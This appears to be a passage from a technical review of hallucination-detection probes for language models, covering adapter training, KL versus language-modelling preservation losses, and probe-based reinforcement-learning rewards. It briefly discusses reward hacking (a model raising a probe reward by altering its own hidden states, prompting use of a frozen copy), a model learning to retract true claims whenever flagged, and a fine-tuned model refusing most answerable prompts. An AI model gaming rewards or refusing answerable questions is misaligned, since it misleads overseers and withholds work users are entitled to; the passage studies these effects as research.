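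Mathematics is the exception, with recall rising from 57% to 69% for the smaller Llama but falling from 69% to 65% for the larger one, although the AUC went up slightly. Obeso and colleagues describe the adapted probe as the strongest in every setting, which is true of the AUCs but not of this recall figure. The fall could easily be chance, because the test has 500 problems. If the larger Llama got 100 of them wrong, a fall of four percentage points would mean that the probe detected four fewer wrong answers.

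Fine-tuning without a detection loss probably would not have helped the probe. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters to answer short factual questions, using LoRA and two of its variants but no detection loss. Linear probes on the resulting hidden states gave mixed results. Fine-tuning did help detectors that compare several sampled answers, apparently because the answers became more uniform in length. The models and tasks differ from those of Obeso and colleagues, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the adapted probe's gain comes from the detection loss.

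A bigger head on frozen states might give the same gain as adapters. The idea deserves a proper test, but *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* provides only weak evidence for it. The paper reports an AUC of 0.953 on LongFact answers from Qwen 2.5 7B for its small neural network, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. But its AUC and accuracy figures for these probes are identical to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different measures. Its AUC for perplexity is 0.46, worse than guessing, whereas Obeso and colleagues got 0.71 to 0.76 on LongFact answers from the two Llamas. And at a 10% false positive rate, the network raised recall by only about one percentage point.

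### What the model loses

Language-modelling loss made up 1% of the training objective for the adapters in the table, which gave the model's original behaviour a little protection. Obeso and colleagues also trained adapters for the smaller Llama without any preservation term, and the AUC was the same to four decimal places (0.8938). They then compared the adapted model with the original in three ways.

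| Measure | Original model | Adapted, no regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.105 |
| Win rate against the original | 50% | 35.9% |
| MMLU accuracy | 70.9% | 63.4% |

The KL divergence is an average over the tokens of answers that the original model wrote to 750 prompts from Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of demanding user requests. If the original model gives a word a probability of 90% and the adapted model gives it 74%, with the other words sharing the difference in proportion, the KL divergence for that token is about 0.10. A change of this size at every token would produce the measured average. The real changes are probably less even, with many tokens barely affected and a few affected a lot. The KL divergence shows that the adapted model differs from the one the developer tested before adding the detector, but not whether its text is better or worse.

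The win rate is closer to what a user would notice. GPT-4.1 compared the two models' answers to Arena-Hard-Auto prompts and chose the adapted model's answer 35.9% of the time, with a 90% confidence interval from about 34% to 38%. If users' choices matched GPT-4.1's, they would choose the original model's answer nearly twice as often as the adapted model's.

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and in this test the model writes out its reasoning before choosing. The adapted model gets 7.5 fewer questions right per 100, so it makes about a quarter more mistakes than before. The standard error on each score is 0.4 points, so the drop is not noise. Removing the adapters would restore the original score, but the score stays lower while they are in use.

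This loss could cancel out the gain in detection. The following illustration assumes that the LongFact detection rates also apply to 100 exam questions. The original model makes 29 mistakes, and a frozen probe misses 41% of them, which leaves 12 undetected. The adapted model makes 37 mistakes, and its probe misses 32% of them, which also leaves 12. After false alarms, the original gives about 64 correct answers without a flag and the adapted model about 57. On these assumptions, the whole system is worse with the better detector, because the user sees just as many undetected errors and seven fewer unflagged correct answers.

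Obeso and colleagues published the gains for five models but the losses only for the smaller Llama, so larger models might lose less or more. With the 1% weight on language-modelling loss used for the main results, the win rate was still only 34.4%, though much stronger regularisation avoids most of the damage.

### More cautious answers

Obeso and colleagues also noticed that some adapted models became more willing to admit that they didn't know something, which might be a welcome change. This happened only when regularisation was light and the head was moved from its usual place to the final layer, directly before the output matrix. The low win rates come from models with the head in its usual place, so extra caution is unlikely to explain them.

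They give four examples, all generated by always choosing the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the differences. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* (2025), the first version of their paper, includes all four but abridges the two longest.

Romain Poite refereed a rugby match between Georgia and Portugal in February 2022. When asked who the referee was, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama names Chris Busby with no sign of doubt. The adapted model also gives a wrong name, "Christopher Lincoln", but adds that it can't confirm this and that a more reliable source is needed.

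Another question is which singer-songwriter's name is an anagram of "O UGLY NINE". The smaller Llama answers Lynyrd Skynyrd, which is a band and has the wrong letters. The adapted version replies that it couldn't find any information on such a singer. That is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't suit a puzzle that only requires rearranging the letters to get Neil Young.

In the third example, the prompt asks for a specific treatment plan for a woman with mania three days after giving birth. The original model recommends lithium at 600 to 900 mg a day and calls it generally compatible with breastfeeding. Obeso and colleagues consider the dose too low for acute mania and the reassurance overstated, and they describe the errors as potentially life-threatening. The printed part of the adapted model's answer gives no doses, warns about breastfeeding and says the patient may need hospital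 care. It still lists valproate as an option, although their annotator, checking another answer about the same condition, noted that valproate is contraindicated as a first-line treatment.

In the last example, a user asks for evidence on collagen for knee arthritis. The original smaller Llama cites three studies with authors, volumes and page numbers. The adapted model also cites studies, but its reference list contains an apology and a statement that it couldn't find them. The body of the answer still includes the claims based on those studies, and repeats one claim in nearly the same words. A reader who skips the references would not learn that the sources couldn't be found.

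The detection loss doesn't reward caution, and it isn't clear why the effect depends on the final layer. One guess is that training sorts the final layer's hidden states into right and wrong, and the output matrix is applied directly to those states, so words of doubt can become more likely when a state looks wrong.

The change helps users if the model expresses doubt mostly about things it gets wrong. If it expresses doubt about everything obscure, users also lose true details and may learn to ignore the warnings. The effect also depends on whether users check the answers. A doctor who would have relied on the lithium dose is better off without it, but one who would have looked it up anyway loses a starting point and doesn't get the specific answer they asked for.

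Four hand-picked examples can't settle this. Obeso and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal and did not measure how often the adapted models hedge or how often the hedged claims are false. The examples are also one-sided, since the original answer contained errors in at least three of them and caution could do little harm there. It would be more informative to measure how often the adapted models still answer questions that the original model answers correctly.

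## Limiting the damage: language-modelling loss compared with KL divergence

Developers can avoid most of this damage. Using one preservation term, Obeso and colleagues trained an adapted Llama that did about as well as the original on general requests and exam questions and kept nine-tenths of the adapters' gain in AUC. When they used a different term at the same weight, the model ended up further from the original than it did with almost no protection.

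### The combined loss

The training objective is a weighted average of two losses:

L_total = (1 − λ) · L_probe + λ · L_preserve

L_probe is the detection loss on the labelled tokens and spans, and L_preserve is either language-modelling loss or KL divergence. Training uses only L_probe at λ = 0 and only L_preserve at λ = 1.

Other papers arrange the formula differently, so their weights are easy to misread. *RAGognizer* adds λ times the detection loss to the LM loss, so a larger λ there means less protection. If λ has the value w in that formula, the equivalent λ in the one above is 1/(1 + w). For example, w = 1 gives 0.5 and w = 99 gives 0.01.

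### Why the two terms look interchangeable

Suppose that at some point in a text the original model gives each possible next token x the probability p(x), and the adapted model gives it q(x). If the next token is x, the LM loss is −ln q(x). If the original model also wrote the training text, x turns up with probability p(x), so over unlimited text the average loss is

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

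The first sum on the right is the entropy of the original model's distribution, p, which training can't change because it doesn't depend on q. The second is the KL divergence with p as its first argument, KL(p‖q). Minimising the LM loss is therefore the same as minimising this divergence, and both are lowest when q equals p. *Chinese Decision* (2026), a paper on models that output probabilities for a set of choices, uses the same identity to train on labels that spread their weight over several answers.

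For example, if the original model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its average LM loss on its own text is the entropy, 0.898. A model that gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 instead has an average loss of 0.921 on that text. The difference, 0.023, is the KL divergence.

Obeso and colleagues put the adapted model first in their KL term, the reverse of the order in the derivation. Both versions are zero only when the two models' output distributions match, so minimising either one alone has the same optimum. They can still lead to different compromises when the detection loss moves the adapted model away from that optimum.

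### What breaks the equivalence

The derivation requires unlimited text sampled from the original model's unaltered probabilities. The labelled answers that Obeso and colleagues used for training don't meet these conditions. The discussion below assumes that they computed the LM loss on those answers, the simplest reading of their description.

With limited data, most contexts appear only once, followed by a single token. The LM loss at that position is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of 1, whatever probability the original model gave it. A model that trains on the same answers for long enough can therefore lower its loss by memorising them. The KL term doesn't have this problem, because even when a context appears only once, it compares the model's probabilities for all 128,000 tokens with the original model's.

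The sampling temperature matters too. Before drawing a token, software can divide the model's scores by a number called the temperature, which has the effect of raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Obeso and colleagues generated the long answers at temperature 0.1, so the power is 10. This is what happens to the three tokens from the example:

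| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Tenth power | 0.0060 | 0.0000059 | 0.0000000001 |
| Probability at temperature 0.1 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 | 0.00000002 |

The first token now appears 999 times in 1,000 instead of 600. On such text the original model has an average LM loss of 0.51, while a model that has learned the bottom row has a loss of 0.008. Minimising the LM loss therefore turns a model that chose among three tokens into one that almost always picks the same token. Its KL divergence from the original is about 0.50 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Putting the original model first would raise the divergence to 2.97 nats, because that order heavily penalises a model for ruling out tokens that the original often used.

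The effect begins with the first training step. The adapters initially leave the model unchanged, so the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero. The gradient of the LM loss with respect to a token's score is the model's probability for the token minus the token's share of the training samples. For the first token that is 0.6 − 0.999, or about −0.4, so training raises its score. If the samples were drawn at temperature 1, the average gradient would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

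The temperature has little effect on the KL term because the text supplies only the contexts, and the target is the original model's full distribution. Low-temperature text makes the training contexts less varied, but the target probabilities at each one are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

This may explain the results below, but Obeso and colleagues did not test it. They attribute the results to overfitting to the training text more generally. This explanation would be easy to check by generating the training answers again at temperature 1, or by measuring whether the adapted model's distributions have become narrower. The effect would be smaller on real text than in the example, because the next word is often nearly certain. If the top token has a probability of 0.95, sharpening the distribution completely gives a divergence of only about 0.05.

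The smaller Llama's adapters were trained on about 25,000 answers, of which 10,000 were its own. The other 60% came from the other four models. On those answers, the LM loss trains the adapted Llama to imitate other models' choice of words, which does not help preserve the original Llama's behaviour. The KL term still compares the adapted Llama with the original, regardless of which model produced the text.

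Another problem with using these answers is that Obeso and colleagues wrote the prompts to draw out mistakes. If an answer contains an invented date, the LM loss falls when the model gives that date a higher probability. This loss is meant to protect the generator, but it may be training the generator to repeat hallucinations, including those of four other models. Obeso and colleagues did not measure whether the adapted models made more factual errors.

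*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows that a model trained with this kind of imitation can learn to write in a more professional style while becoming much less reliable. Li and Liu fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 1,000 examples of financial writing, using a version of LoRA that stores the original weights at lower precision, and had it summarise 240 financial texts. The rate of sums of money that the source text didn't support rose from 5.4% to 82.5%, and to 90.8% when the training also included financial questions and arithmetic. The same figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", kept appearing in summaries of unrelated texts. These rates don't carry over to detection adapters, which are also trained on the probe loss, whereas Li and Liu's model was trained only on imitation.

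### What happened when the weight went up

Obeso and colleagues trained adapters for the smaller Llama with each preservation term at nine weights. These are the results for two of the weights. For comparison, the original model scores 70.9% on MMLU, and its frozen probe has an AUC of 0.854.

| Preservation term | λ | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM loss | 0.01 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.8938 |
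| LM loss | 0.50 | 0.0610 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.8880 |
| KL divergence | 0.01 | 0.0506 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.8939 |
| KL divergence | 0.50 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.8898 |

At a weight of 0.01, the choice of term makes almost no difference. With either term, GPT-4.1 picked the original model's answers about two-thirds of the time, much as it did without a preservation term. Raising the weight to 0.50 cut the KL divergence by a factor of 11 with the KL term but increased it by about a fifth with LM loss.

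Protecting the model with the KL term lowered the detection AUC by only 0.004, so the adapters kept 0.036 of their 0.040 gain over the frozen probe. This makes sense because the probe needs hidden states that are easier to read but doesn't need the model's output to change. Evidently the adapters can change the hidden states in ways that help the probe and hardly affect the next word.

Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL term, and the win rates at 0.50 support this recommendation. The 90% confidence interval for the win rate is roughly 51% to 55% with the KL term and 45% to 49% with LM loss. The KL divergences are weaker evidence than they look, because one of the models was trained to minimise KL divergence.

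LM loss did better on MMLU, though. At a weight of 0.50 it scored 72.1%, the highest in the table. Its lead of 0.9 points over the KL term could be chance, as each score has a standard error of 0.4. Its lead of 1.2 points over the original model is slightly less likely to be chance, at about two standard errors of the difference.

This was also the model furthest from the original. Its KL divergence was higher than that of the model at λ = 0.01, yet its win rate was 13 points higher and its MMLU score nearly five points higher. So KL divergence is a poor guide to quality when the divergences are this large, because a model can change in harmless or even useful ways. Perhaps exam questions, which have one right answer, benefit when a model favours its most likely words or picks up patterns from a larger Llama, while open-ended requests don't. This is a guess, and one good exam score is weak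 evidence for it.

A developer who cares mostly about factual questions might reasonably try both terms. For a general assistant, the KL term is the safer default because it keeps the model close to one the developer has already tested.

The win rates for the full range of weights show how much protection was necessary:

| λ | Win rate, LM loss | Win rate, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34.4% | 32.5% |
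| 0.05 | 39.0% | 39.7% |
| 0.10 | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| 0.20 | 42.0% | 44.7% |
| 0.50 | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| 0.90 | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| 0.99 | 50.4% | 52.4% |
| 0.999 | 48.7% | 48.9% |
| 0.9999 | 48.2% | 46.3% |

With the KL term, the win rate rises until the preservation weight reaches 0.50, then stays flat up to 0.99. The preservation and detection losses have equal weights at 0.50, while at 0.99 preservation has 99 times the weight of detection. With LM loss, the win rate reaches 50% only at 0.99, where the difference between the two terms is within the margin of error.

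The bottom two rows are odd. When preservation makes up 99.99% of the objective, the adapted model should be almost identical to the original and win about half the time, but it won 46.3% of the time, with an interval of about 44% to 49%. The intervals reflect only the sampling of judged comparisons, and a second training run might well give a different figure, so gaps of a few points in this table mean little. For the same reason, the 52.8% and 53.3% don't show that the adapters improved the model.

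### How other fine-tuned models fared

All of these figures come from one 8-billion-parameter model. Most other work on preserving a model's abilities concerns fine-tuning for ordinary writing tasks, which, unlike detection, require the text to change. That work still gives some idea of how large the losses can be and how reliably a penalty prevents them.

In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) tested four Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained LoRA adapters, which had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model, on 1,000 examples of one task at a time, such as writing headlines or simplifying text. They tried a KL penalty, continued training on ordinary web text with the usual language-modelling loss, and combinations of the two. They measured general ability by the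 average score on six benchmarks, including MMLU and a programming test, and the gain on the new task by the rise in a score for similarity to reference answers.

| Protection | General ability lost (points) | Gain on the new task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
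| Web text | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Web text and KL penalty of 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Web text and KL penalty of 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Without protection, the models lost a quarter of their general ability, even though the training sets were tiny. The loss grew with model size, from 9 points for the smallest to 21 for the largest. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model. A larger Llama may therefore not lose less ability from detection adapters than the smaller one did.

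LM loss on web text removed about two-thirds of the damage while barely reducing performance on the new task. People wrote this text on many subjects, and it resembles the models' original training data, whereas five models generated the labelled answers of Obeso and colleagues at low temperature from factual prompts. LM loss may therefore be a reasonable way to preserve a model if the text is broad enough. The KL penalty still preserved more, though at its stronger settings it also held back learning.

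Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained four models on new documents, including 5,000 invented news stories, and found that a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 helped in some cases and not in others. For Llama 3.1 8B, training on the news stories lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 85.3% to 68.1%, or to 64.9% with the KL penalty. The penalty worked well for the smallest model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, whose mathematics score fell from 37.2% to 23.9% after training without the penalty but only to 36.2% with it.

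These KL runs changed all of the model's weights, and the experiment didn't combine the penalty with LoRA. The penalty also conflicts with the task, because a model can't learn that a fact has changed without changing the probabilities of the words that state it. Detection has no such conflict, so there is good reason to expect the KL term to do better there. But given the mixed results, a developer can't assume it has worked without testing the model.

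Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that performance fell most in instruction following, mathematics and programming, skills the models had mainly gained in the later stages of their original training. Scores on broader tests of knowledge and reasoning fell much less.

The paper's own method makes KL divergence the main training objective. A frozen copy of the model reads the beginning of a document and then the next sentence, while the model in training reads only that sentence and learns to match the copy's probabilities. This moves the information from the document into the weights. In most cases, the models learned more and lost less than with ordinary fine-tuning. The method teaches a model new facts, so it can't directly replace a detection loss, but it adds to the evidence that matching full distributions does less harm than imitating single tokens.

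A lower learning rate also prevented much of the damage. When Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the learning rate to limit the damage, ordinary fine-tuning on the news stories left Llama's instruction-following score at 82.0% instead of 68.1%. Its accuracy on questions about the stories fell only from 35.1% to 33.9%.

Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to detection, sorting financial headlines into 35 types of event. They trained LoRA adapters for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 200,000 labelled headlines. With no preservation term, the best runs kept general abilities close to the original model's. Most of these runs used a low learning rate and a small scaling factor on the adapters' output. The result somewhat overstates how well abilities were preserved, because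 they selected only runs that beat the original model on every test. One of those tests has 198 questions, and the original model's score on it varied by several points when they repeated it, so some training runs probably qualified by luck.

A developer can also penalise changes to the weights rather than to the output. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) tested this while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to solve mathematics problems. Accuracy on other tasks was 4.0 points higher than with plain LoRA. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 0.8 points lower, which is less than the variation between training runs.

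None of this work tests whether a KL penalty in a detector's loss protects the generator. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* includes a KL term in its probe loss and reports that removing it lowers the AUC by 0.02. But the paper describes the generator as frozen, and an unchanged model has zero divergence from itself, so this result doesn't show whether the term protects a generator.

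### Choosing the weight

The value 0.50 is only a starting point. Riemer and colleagues add the KL penalty to the task loss without reducing the task loss's weight, so their coefficient of 0.01 corresponds to λ = 0.0099. That penalty prevented nearly all the damage in their experiments. Obeso and colleagues used almost the same value, but their model won only 32.5% of comparisons.

One reason is that λ weights the losses without accounting for their sizes. Obeso and colleagues' probe loss sums penalties over all the tokens in an answer, counting those in marked spans ten times, while their KL loss is an average per token. For a 1,000-token answer, software that follows both definitions literally computes a probe loss hundreds or thousands of times larger than software that averages both losses. The same λ would then give very different amounts of protection. A developer should print both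 losses early in training and compare how strongly each one changes the adapters before choosing a range of λ values to test.

It makes sense to space the weights by the ratio λ/(1 − λ), which is how heavily preservation counts relative to detection. For instance, ratios of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 correspond to λ of about 0.09, 0.23, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.91. Each run takes under two hours for the smaller Llama, so all five would take less than a day on one processor. The quality tests need prompts that are separate from the training data.

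From these runs, the developer can pick the lowest weight at which the adapted model is worse than the original by no more than a margin fixed in advance. A higher weight risks weakening detection with no useful gain in quality. In the sweep by Obeso and colleagues, the chosen weight would be 0.50, although they tested nothing between 0.20, where the win rate was 44.7%, and 0.50. The chosen model then needs a final test on fresh prompts, because the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is.

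The same search should include the learning rate. If a lower rate gives the same AUC with less drift, a smaller λ may be enough. If the model keeps its quality only at a λ that brings the AUC back to about 0.85, the adapters have no advantage over a frozen probe.

### Choosing the text for the KL term

The KL term needs no labels, so each training step can compute the probe loss on labelled answers, which cost $0.70 each to annotate, and the KL divergence on other text. Riemer and colleagues point out that it also doesn't need a second model in memory, because switching the adapters off restores the original. The extra computation is one more pass of the text through the model with the adapters off.

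The best text consists of requests like those the finished system will receive, with answers generated by the original model at the temperature used in service. Adapters are active on every token, so the mix should include code, mathematics, long conversations and other languages if users will ask for them. Padmanabhan and colleagues' results are a reason to include many prompts with detailed instructions. The mix should also keep some of the factual prompts, because the detection loss acts directly on that kind of text.

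Computing the KL term on factual prompts alone may be enough to protect the model on other tasks. If Obeso and colleagues computed theirs on the labelled answers, its protection carried over to the very different requests in Arena-Hard-Auto, where they measured the divergence of 0.0046. But Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuned models that drifted further from the originals on the training documents didn't consistently lose more ability elsewhere. For instruction-following, the correlations between drift and loss were 0.22 and 0.51 after training on the news stories and −0.54 and −0.55 after training on biomedical texts. A low divergence on the training text therefore doesn't show that the model has kept its abilities on other tasks.

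Answers from the original model never contain the adapted model's own mistakes. If the adapted model starts an answer in a way the original never would, it reaches contexts that the KL term has not covered, and it may drift further. One remedy is to let the adapted model write some of the answers during training and compute the divergence on those. This is a form of on-policy distillation, which *RAFT* (2026) combines with ordinary fine-tuning to reduce the loss of general abilities. Generating these answers slows training, so the method is probably worth trying only if the adapted model still writes worse than the original when the KL divergence on the original's answers is already low.

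## Training the model on the detector's signal

With enough regularisation, an adapted generator writes about as well as the original. Some researchers hope that the labelled hallucinations used to train a detector might also be used to train the generator to hallucinate less.

### Joint training with a supplied source

*RAGognizer* tests this on questions that come with source passages, and counts anything the passages don't support as a hallucination. The questions concern facts from Wikipedia with references dated after May 23, 2024, too late for the models that wrote the training answers to have learned them. One version of each question includes the passage with the answer, and the other includes only similar passages, so the right response is to decline. Llama-2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Mistral 7B answered about 2,300 prompts of each kind, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the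 unsupported tokens.

The training loss is

L = L_LM + λ · L_det, with λ = 1

L_LM is the language-modelling loss and L_det is the detection loss. Both are summed over the tokens of the answer and given equal weight. The detection head is a small neural network on the middle layer. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on reference answers with only the language-modelling loss.

| Share of prompts (%) | Llama-2, original | Llama-2, joint training | Llama-2, reference answers | Qwen3-4B, original | Qwen3-4B, joint training |
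|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, all prompts | 57.0 | 13.3 | 43.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Hallucinations, answerable | 43.0 | 15.5 | 60.9 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Hallucinations, unanswerable | 70.9 | 11.1 | 26.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Refusals, answerable | 9.9 | 3.7 | 58.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Refusals, unanswerable | 36.2 | 86.7 | 74.8 | 87.5 | 92.3 |

The paper gives only overall refusal rates. The split in the table is calculated from those rates and the published share of prompts that each model correctly answered or declined.

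About two-thirds of Llama-2's improvement came on unanswerable prompts, mostly because the model learned to refuse them. A system that answers from company documents needs to do this without also refusing questions it could answer. Llama-2 refused fewer answerable prompts after training, and its hallucinations on them still fell by 27 points, so it must also have become better at keeping to the source.

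It is less clear that the detection loss caused the improvement. That loss requires labelled answers, which the four models wrote, whereas the comparison run used reference answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two runs differ in training text as well as loss. If Llama-2 was trained on answers from Llama 3.1 and the newer Mistral, it may simply have learned to imitate better models. Training on the same labelled answers with λ = 0 would have tested this.

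The comparison run also failed, refusing 58% of the answerable prompts and hallucinating on 61% of them. Because these figures add up to 119%, at least 19% of the prompts must have drawn a refusal that also counted as a hallucination, presumably because the model claimed that the source lacked an answer it contained. So the model's main fault was refusing too much, and its hallucination rate is a weaker measure of invented facts than it appears.

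Joint training prevented only two hallucinations per 100 prompts in Qwen3-4B. Even before joint training, Qwen hallucinated less than half as often as the trained Llama-2, which dates from 2023. A developer still using Llama-2 would reduce hallucinations more by switching to Qwen than by applying this training. The researchers did not fine-tune Qwen on reference answers, so the results don't show whether the detection loss worked better than ordinary fine-tuning would have.

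*RAGognizer* measures language quality by the share of responses that aren't malformed, and reports that it remained high. This measure misses responses that are well formed but dull, repetitive or badly reasoned. The adapted Llama that lost two-thirds of its comparisons in Obeso and colleagues' tests might well have scored well on it. Even on this measure, Llama-2 got worse, with malformed responses rising from 0.07% to 1.59%. The researchers acknowledge that they benchmarked only hallucination, so the effect on mathematics, code or longer writing is unknown.

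The detector produced by this training is good at finding unsupported content. On question-answering data from another source, its token-level AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.70 for an adapted probe from Obeso and colleagues. When the prompt supplied no source and the answer depended on what the model knew, the probe did slightly better, with a response-level AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.69. Each detector did better on the kind of hallucination labeled in its training data.

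### Rewards from a frozen copy

The detector can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used this method to teach Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct itself, with prompts from LongFact++. They count a factual claim as a hallucination if Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, marks it as not supported. Unlike Obeso and colleagues, they don't count claims for which the search finds too little information.

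A localisation probe reads the hidden states and marks where each factual claim begins and ends. A classification probe then estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported. If that probability is at least 0.7, the software presents the claim to Gemma in a separate context, as a student's work, and prompts it to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Gemma chooses one of these options and writes a short passage to carry it out.

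Two reward probes score these passages. One estimates the probability that a correction replaces the error with something true, and the other the probability that a retraction withdraws the right thing. Both were trained on about 660,000 passages that the original Gemma wrote and Gemini graded. Only 15% of the original Gemma's attempted corrections fixed the error.

During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text from the model being trained. If they read the trained model's own states, that model could raise its reward by changing those states without writing anything better. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), on training a model to write practice tasks in mathematics and programming, uses a frozen copy for the same reason. It also suggests checking, before training, how much the reward varies across the model's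 current output. A probe can classify test examples well and still give nearly every new attempt the same score, so the model has almost nothing to learn from.

*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a similar arrangement as a filter. An ordinary checker rewards correct answers, and the output of a probe on a frozen model determines whether each response keeps its reward. The probe detects reasoning steps that the model wrote after it could already give the right answer.

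Prasad and colleagues' probes detect only whether a passage addresses the error, so the original Gemma also checks that it is readable and specific. An unreadable passage gets a reward of −0.2 and a vague one gets zero. Retractions are easier than corrections, so their reward can't exceed 0.65, and a penalty on them grows whenever they make up more than 40% of the total.

The model first learned the easier option, retracting errors rather than fixing them. In the first 60 steps, the share of detected errors that it properly retracted rose from 13% to 50%, while the share it fixed fell from 4% to 3%. By step 360, with the penalty in effect, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

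### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the complete system reduces hallucinations by 58%. It inserts each correction or retraction into the answer right after the faulty claim, and the model continues writing from there. They also tested a version that records the corrections and retractions separately and leaves the answer unchanged. The figures below are per-answer averages over three random seeds, calculated from their published results.

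| Set-up | Unsupported claims in the answer | Net number resolved | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 17.5 | – | – |
| Original model, passages inserted | 13.0 | 1.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, passages separate | 15.8 | 3.7 | 31% |
| Trained model, passages inserted | 9.7 | 2.1 | 57% |
| Trained model, best of 32 passages inserted | 9.6 | 2.2 | 58% |

Ten of the 58 points come from the trained model's ordinary writing, which contains 15.8 unsupported claims instead of 17.5. The rewards applied only to corrections and retractions, so this improvement is a side effect. Another 35 points come from inserting the corrections and retractions into the text. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the model writes more cautiously once its own corrections are in the text.

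The last 13 points of the reduction come from errors that the passages resolve. The passages resolve 3.1 of the remaining 9.6 unsupported claims but also cast doubt on 0.9 correct ones, for a net of 2.2. The software doesn't delete false claims, so a reader still sees all 9.6, along with about six interruptions such as "actually, let me check that". If a claim counts as a hallucination even when a correction follows it, the reduction is 45%.

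More than half of the 58% reduction requires no change to the generator's weights. The original Gemma achieved a 31% reduction with the monitor and inserted passages, the same as the trained model achieved with separate passages. A developer could therefore start with frozen probes and inserted corrections, and consider reinforcement learning only if those aren't enough.

Reinforcement learning improved the model more than imitation did. Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma to copy corrections and retractions from the reward probes' training data (the number of training steps suggests they used only the successful ones). The reduction was 39% with the passages inserted and 10% with them kept separate, and the model's ordinary writing didn't improve. This result comes from a single seed, but the gap of about 17 points between it and reinforcement learning is large. Choosing the best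 of 32 passages added only one more point.

A model can also reduce its errors by making fewer claims. The trained model didn't do this in its ordinary answers, which averaged 63.4 factual claims, compared with 63.6 for the original. With passages inserted, the average fell to 59.1. Unsupported claims fell by more than the total did, so these answers contained about three more claims that Gemini did not mark as unsupported. Some of those may be statements in the corrections, and others may be claims that the search couldn't settle.

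### How the monitor performs in use

The classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out data with the boundaries of each claim already marked. In the full system, it must rely on the localisation probe's boundaries and the trained model's hidden states. Its precision (the share of flagged claims that are unsupported) was 85% and its recall was 56% with passages inserted, compared with 88% and 61% with passages separate.

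Suppose the trained model makes 100 unsupported claims with passages inserted. The monitor misses 44 of them. Of the 56 it catches, the model fixes 12, properly retracts 20 and mishandles 24. In one mishandled example, the model had invented the people behind *Eisner v. Macomber*, a US Supreme Court decision on taxing stock dividends. When the monitor flagged the invented details, the model wrote that the case itself didn't seem to exist.

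False alarms became more harmful after training. When the monitor wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma maintained the claim nearly 40% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. Maintaining a claim earned no reward, so the model in effect learned to treat every flag as correct. With the monitor at 85% precision, the trained model still resolves far more errors than it creates, but a developer who lowered the monitor's threshold to catch more errors would also get more retractions of true statements.

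Inserted passages can also disrupt an answer. In one legal example, the model corrected a detail of a case, later denied having heard of it, and then alternated between describing the case and retracting its description. Prasad and colleagues found such breakdowns in about 3% of answers. They found little change in quality on benchmarks and preference tests, but those tests excluded the inserted passages.

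Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, using the same prompts and search tools. If Gemini consistently labels some true claims as false, the system can learn to retract them, and the grading will count those retractions as correct. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 randomly chosen examples by hand, which should have exposed gross failures, but they don't report how often their judgments differed from Gemini's.

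### What the rewards cost

Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the same 9.8 million passages with Gemini would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, about 90 times as much.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels that the probes needed. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded the 660,000 passages. At the same search fee per request, this labeling comes to roughly $60,000, which brings the saving on a single training run closer to fivefold. Later runs could reuse the probes, so their rewards would cost only a few thousand dollars.

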